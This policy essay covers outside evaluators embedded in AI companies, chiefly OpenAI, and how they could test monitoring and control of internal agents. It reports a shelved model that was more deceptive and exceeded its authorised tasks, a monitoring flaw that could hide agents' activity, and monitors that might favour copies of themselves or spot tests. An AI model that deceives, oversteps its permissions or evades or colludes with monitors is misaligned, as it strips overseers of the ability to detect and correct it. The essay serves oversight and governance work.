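The main safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI give outsiders no firm right to check. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the relevant passages. Anthropic's policy provides for evaluations by external parties "as appropriate", Google DeepMind's uses the same phrase, and OpenAI's offers third-party evaluation "when available and feasible". Each company decides when these conditions hold. On paper, OpenAI's guidelines are the clearest about who can stop a run, though that person is always an employee.

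### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model through an external interface shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. These tests also can't show whether a company's monitors cover all its agents or how staff respond to alerts.

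In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the developer with access to its systems, staff and documents. Inspectors in banking, nuclear power and meat production already work on site. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring. One of the flaws the test exposed could have hidden agents' activity from the monitors. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

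Amodei has since committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" on September 12. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, named the first four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
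| Goodfire | Models' internal activity, to monitor and debug training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what existing monitors missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run, and a separate test of monitors has preliminary agreement |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a public report on released models only |

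OpenAI offers embedded evaluators considerable access, including to source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs (OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). But Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

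Conversations with staff are the most restricted part of the assessors' access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for such assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

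Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Suppose an engineer mentions that the night shift ignores most alerts. Apollo could check the alert records and publish the finding if they confirm it. If the records don't show when anyone read an alert, and OpenAI won't confirm the engineer's claim, readers might learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement.

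Disagreements between Transluce and OpenAI go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The committee can halt the release of a model under terms that OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in 2025.

OpenAI can ask both Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information from their reports. It cannot have a finding removed from Apollo's report just because it is unfavourable, and both organisations can say publicly how redactions affected their conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls this right to explain its conditions and limits an essential part of the agreement. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI's general principles for outside assessors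 also call for time to fix the problems they find before publication. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that someone could exploit, as long as the report still says that the flaw existed.

Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will examine at least one. This restriction is harder to defend than the other one, because these models matter most for control and the public has no other way to learn about them. OpenAI's own oversight body, the Safety and Security Committee, will receive the complete findings.

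Mowshowitz seems right that the pilot is good news but falls short of Altman's promise. It also falls short of what Charnock and colleagues recommend. They want continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter, and they want assessors to have the same access as employees who do similar work. Continuity matters because the systems change quickly. If the time horizons METR measures keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will more than double during Apollo's four months inside OpenAI.

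Developers have reason to be cautious, because evaluators may overhear trade secrets and a court can order a company to hand over what the evaluators wrote. One court ordered Capital One, an American bank, to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues point out that under a voluntary system, only the companies that take part face these risks. They propose company-managed devices, supervised work and vetting, but the system would still be unfair to willing companies unless every developer had to take part.

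### What the evaluators could test

An evaluator who arrives at a company without a specific question can easily spend weeks on whatever the staff choose to present. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore bases evaluations on the developer's safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or refute. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six such claims about monitoring, three of which concern coverage, capability and trust.

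The coverage claim is that monitors run in every setting where the company uses agents internally. An evaluator could start harmless, marked jobs in 100 places chosen at random from the company's inventory and check whether each one reaches the monitor. If all 100 do, probably no more than about 3% of the listed places are uncovered. The inventory may be incomplete, so the evaluator could also compare the computing time in the monitor's logs with the total that the cluster recorded, and ask the company to explain any difference.

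The capability claim is that monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment. To test it, evaluators need to stage rogue deployments on the live systems, and the people who answer the alerts shouldn't know when to expect them. Evidence of ordinary good behaviour can't test the claim because it contains no rogue deployments to detect. Even if the monitors caught 45 of 50 staged deployments, their true recall on such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%.

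The third claim is that the monitors are trusted, and it is the hardest to test. Developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so a monitor may share the aims of the agent it watches. An evaluator could give the monitor matched records of misbehaviour, some by copies of itself and some by unrelated models, and compare its verdicts with those of human readers. If it were more lenient toward its copies, the claim would fail. Equal treatment would be weaker evidence, because a scheming monitor that recognised the test would also treat copies and unrelated models equally.

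monika_j and Hobbhahn also ask whether the company would disclose an incident appropriately. To test this, an evaluator could choose a few dozen past alerts and follow each one through the review, the decision and any report to outsiders. This would show where cases disappear. The proposal leaves containment aside, so even if all its claims held, a company would know only that it would notice a rogue deployment, which is different from being able to stop it.

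Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is closer to a different set of claims, from *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). They concern subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or control. The four claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests reveal no inclination toward it, that no model engaged in it during internal use, and that monitors would detect reasoning about it. The first three are mostly evidence of alignment, so only the fourth would directly support a control claim.

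### Three dismissals and two accounts

Evaluators depend on employees, who know which records are unreliable and which alerts people ignore. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. "Chain of Thought Monitorability", a 2025 paper led by Korbak and Balesni, called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity for safety.

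The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, from the same month, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was communicating with METR in the wrong way, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

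These accounts can both be partly true. A company may have legitimate rules about confidential information, and an employee may break them while doing useful safety work. Without the messages and the policies, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI would have treated the same conduct the same way if the recipient had been, say, a supplier. Whichever account is right, an engineer who has seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an evaluator will probably say less to the next one.

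The pilot's rules for conversations could help because they give employees on an approved list written permission to talk, but the company also learns who talked. It would be better to let evaluators choose whom to interview and keep the names to themselves, with a short list of off-limits topics, such as customers' data. The law gives employees limited help. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to responsible people within the company, but it doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

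The assessors' independence also varies. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Mowshowitz writes that Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI's protocol includes cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. American law provides a precedent for cooling-off periods, since certain senior bank examiners must wait one year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

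Independent assessment can also fail if the question is too narrow. Even an honest evaluator can then produce a favourable report that the company presents as a general endorsement. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

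### What the law asks for

California's SB 53 has the most direct requirement for evidence about internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The developer writes both the assessment and the summary, and the public can't obtain the summaries through records requests. The state can seek fines for violations, but the law doesn't let any agency block a model.

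The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. It requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" conduct model evaluations, and the EU's AI Office receives reports on the models. These duties concern models on the EU market, so although assessment can begin during development, a model that a company uses only internally may never come under the code. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the market under the AI Act, but the company could still use the model in its own offices in California.

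The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's response to both regimes. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI must write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Those conditions resemble a list of defeaters and would be very useful to an evaluator.

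Illinois requires more checking than California does. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, including with the safety framework that each company must publish. Such an audit could establish that a company kept its promises, but a company that promised little could pass even if its control was weak.

At the federal level, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who would presumably apply them. Both deadlines implement the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September.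 OpenAI says its embedded assessments are part of how it meets its commitments under the accord. Because the accord is voluntary, nobody can use it to stop a deployment, though breaking a public promise to the White House would be politically damaging.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

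| Rule | Evidence about internal use | Who receives or checks it | Power to stop a deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code and AI Act | Limited, and tied to models on the EU market | The EU's AI Office and outside evaluators | Yes, on the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | Regular summaries of assessed catastrophic risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No |
| White House accord | Outside audits, with standards for internal controls still to come | Auditors that the companies hire | No |
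| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Not the main target, which is release | A new federal regulator | Yes, before release |
| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | Direct access for evaluators inside the company | Government evaluators | Yes |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what control needs, because it would combine access to internal systems with the power to act on what evaluators find. Approval before release comes late, since a company's staff may already have used the model for months and given it access to source code and the training cluster. One objection to inspecting internal use is that it would bring the government into ordinary research. Lawmakers could limit inspections to agents above a certain level of capability or access, and the bank inspections that Charnock and colleagues describe show that officials can work inside a company without running it.

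### A release that OpenAI shelved

Evidence has to be able to change a decision, as it did at OpenAI in September 2026. The company gave up its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, although no US law could have forced it to. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

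Shelving the release is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can affect its decisions. It is weaker evidence about control, because the tests measured how the model behaved, not whether the safeguards could contain it. A company can also still use a shelved model internally. A model that deceives people and exceeds its permissions would be a particularly poor choice for work on the company's own code.

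OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. The more versions the company tested, the less reassuring it is that this one passed. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing by luck. If a developer tests three equally unsafe versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is 49% (1 − 0.8³). Developers should therefore report failed versions along with the one that passed, and keep some tests that nobody uses during training. An embedded evaluator would be well placed to hold these tests.

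### How much risk is acceptable

Whoever decides also needs a standard, and some industries have a numerical one. Aviation limits catastrophic failures to one per billion hours, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable when an industry imposes it on members of the public.

In AI, Clymer and colleagues offered their 0.1% only as an example, and the leading companies mostly use words, such as Anthropic's "very low". In its governance framework, OpenAI quantifies the harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from one incident, but not its probability. It requires only that the remaining risk be within "acceptable levels" after a suitable safety margin. METR gave no number for rogue deployments either.

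The argument against a numerical limit is that nobody can estimate the probability well enough to apply it. Anthropic gave much the same reason for leaving one out of its 2025 pilot report. A developer with a limit of 0.1% might adjust its assumptions until the answer was 0.09%, and the decimal would make a guess look like a measurement. OpenAI's framework relies on caution instead of a number. When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had. This is a reasonable way to handle doubt about a model's abilities, but it sets no limit on how much doubt about the safeguards is acceptable.

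Numerical risk estimates would let people calculate the combined risk from several companies. If five companies each accept a 1% chance of catastrophe per year, and the risks are independent, the combined chance is about 4.9% a year and nearly 40% over ten years. If each accepts 0.1% a year, the ten-year chance is about 5%. Each company might describe either 1% or 0.1% as low, and without numbers nobody outside could tell which level of risk it had accepted.

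A company also has a reason to accept more risk than the public would. If a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe with $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the owners' expected loss is at most $10 billion, because they can't lose more than the company is worth. If they considered only that loss, they would accept a probability ten times as high as if they had to pay for all the damage. This is the strongest reason for a public body to set the limit on risk, even if developers keep producing most of the evidence.

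Setting a limit on a risk and estimating that risk are separate tasks, so the difficulty of measuring the risk is a weaker objection to a limit than it first appears. A government could decide that a 1% annual risk is too high without knowing whether a given company is above or below it. If the company can't show that its risk is below the limit, the evidence is insufficient, and the decision-maker can ask for tighter permissions or a pause. Without a standard for how strong the evidence must be, the limit would either ban everything or allow anything, so the government would still have to set that standard.

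In the meantime, regulators could set numerical requirements for what evaluators can already measure. They might require monitors to cover 99% of internal agents' activity, set a minimum recall on staged cases chosen by outsiders, and give staff 30 minutes to stop a job after an alert. A company could meet all of these requirements and still face a model that defeats its safeguards, so they couldn't replace a limit on the risk itself. But an inspector could check them within weeks, and a company that missed one would struggle to argue that its agents were under control.
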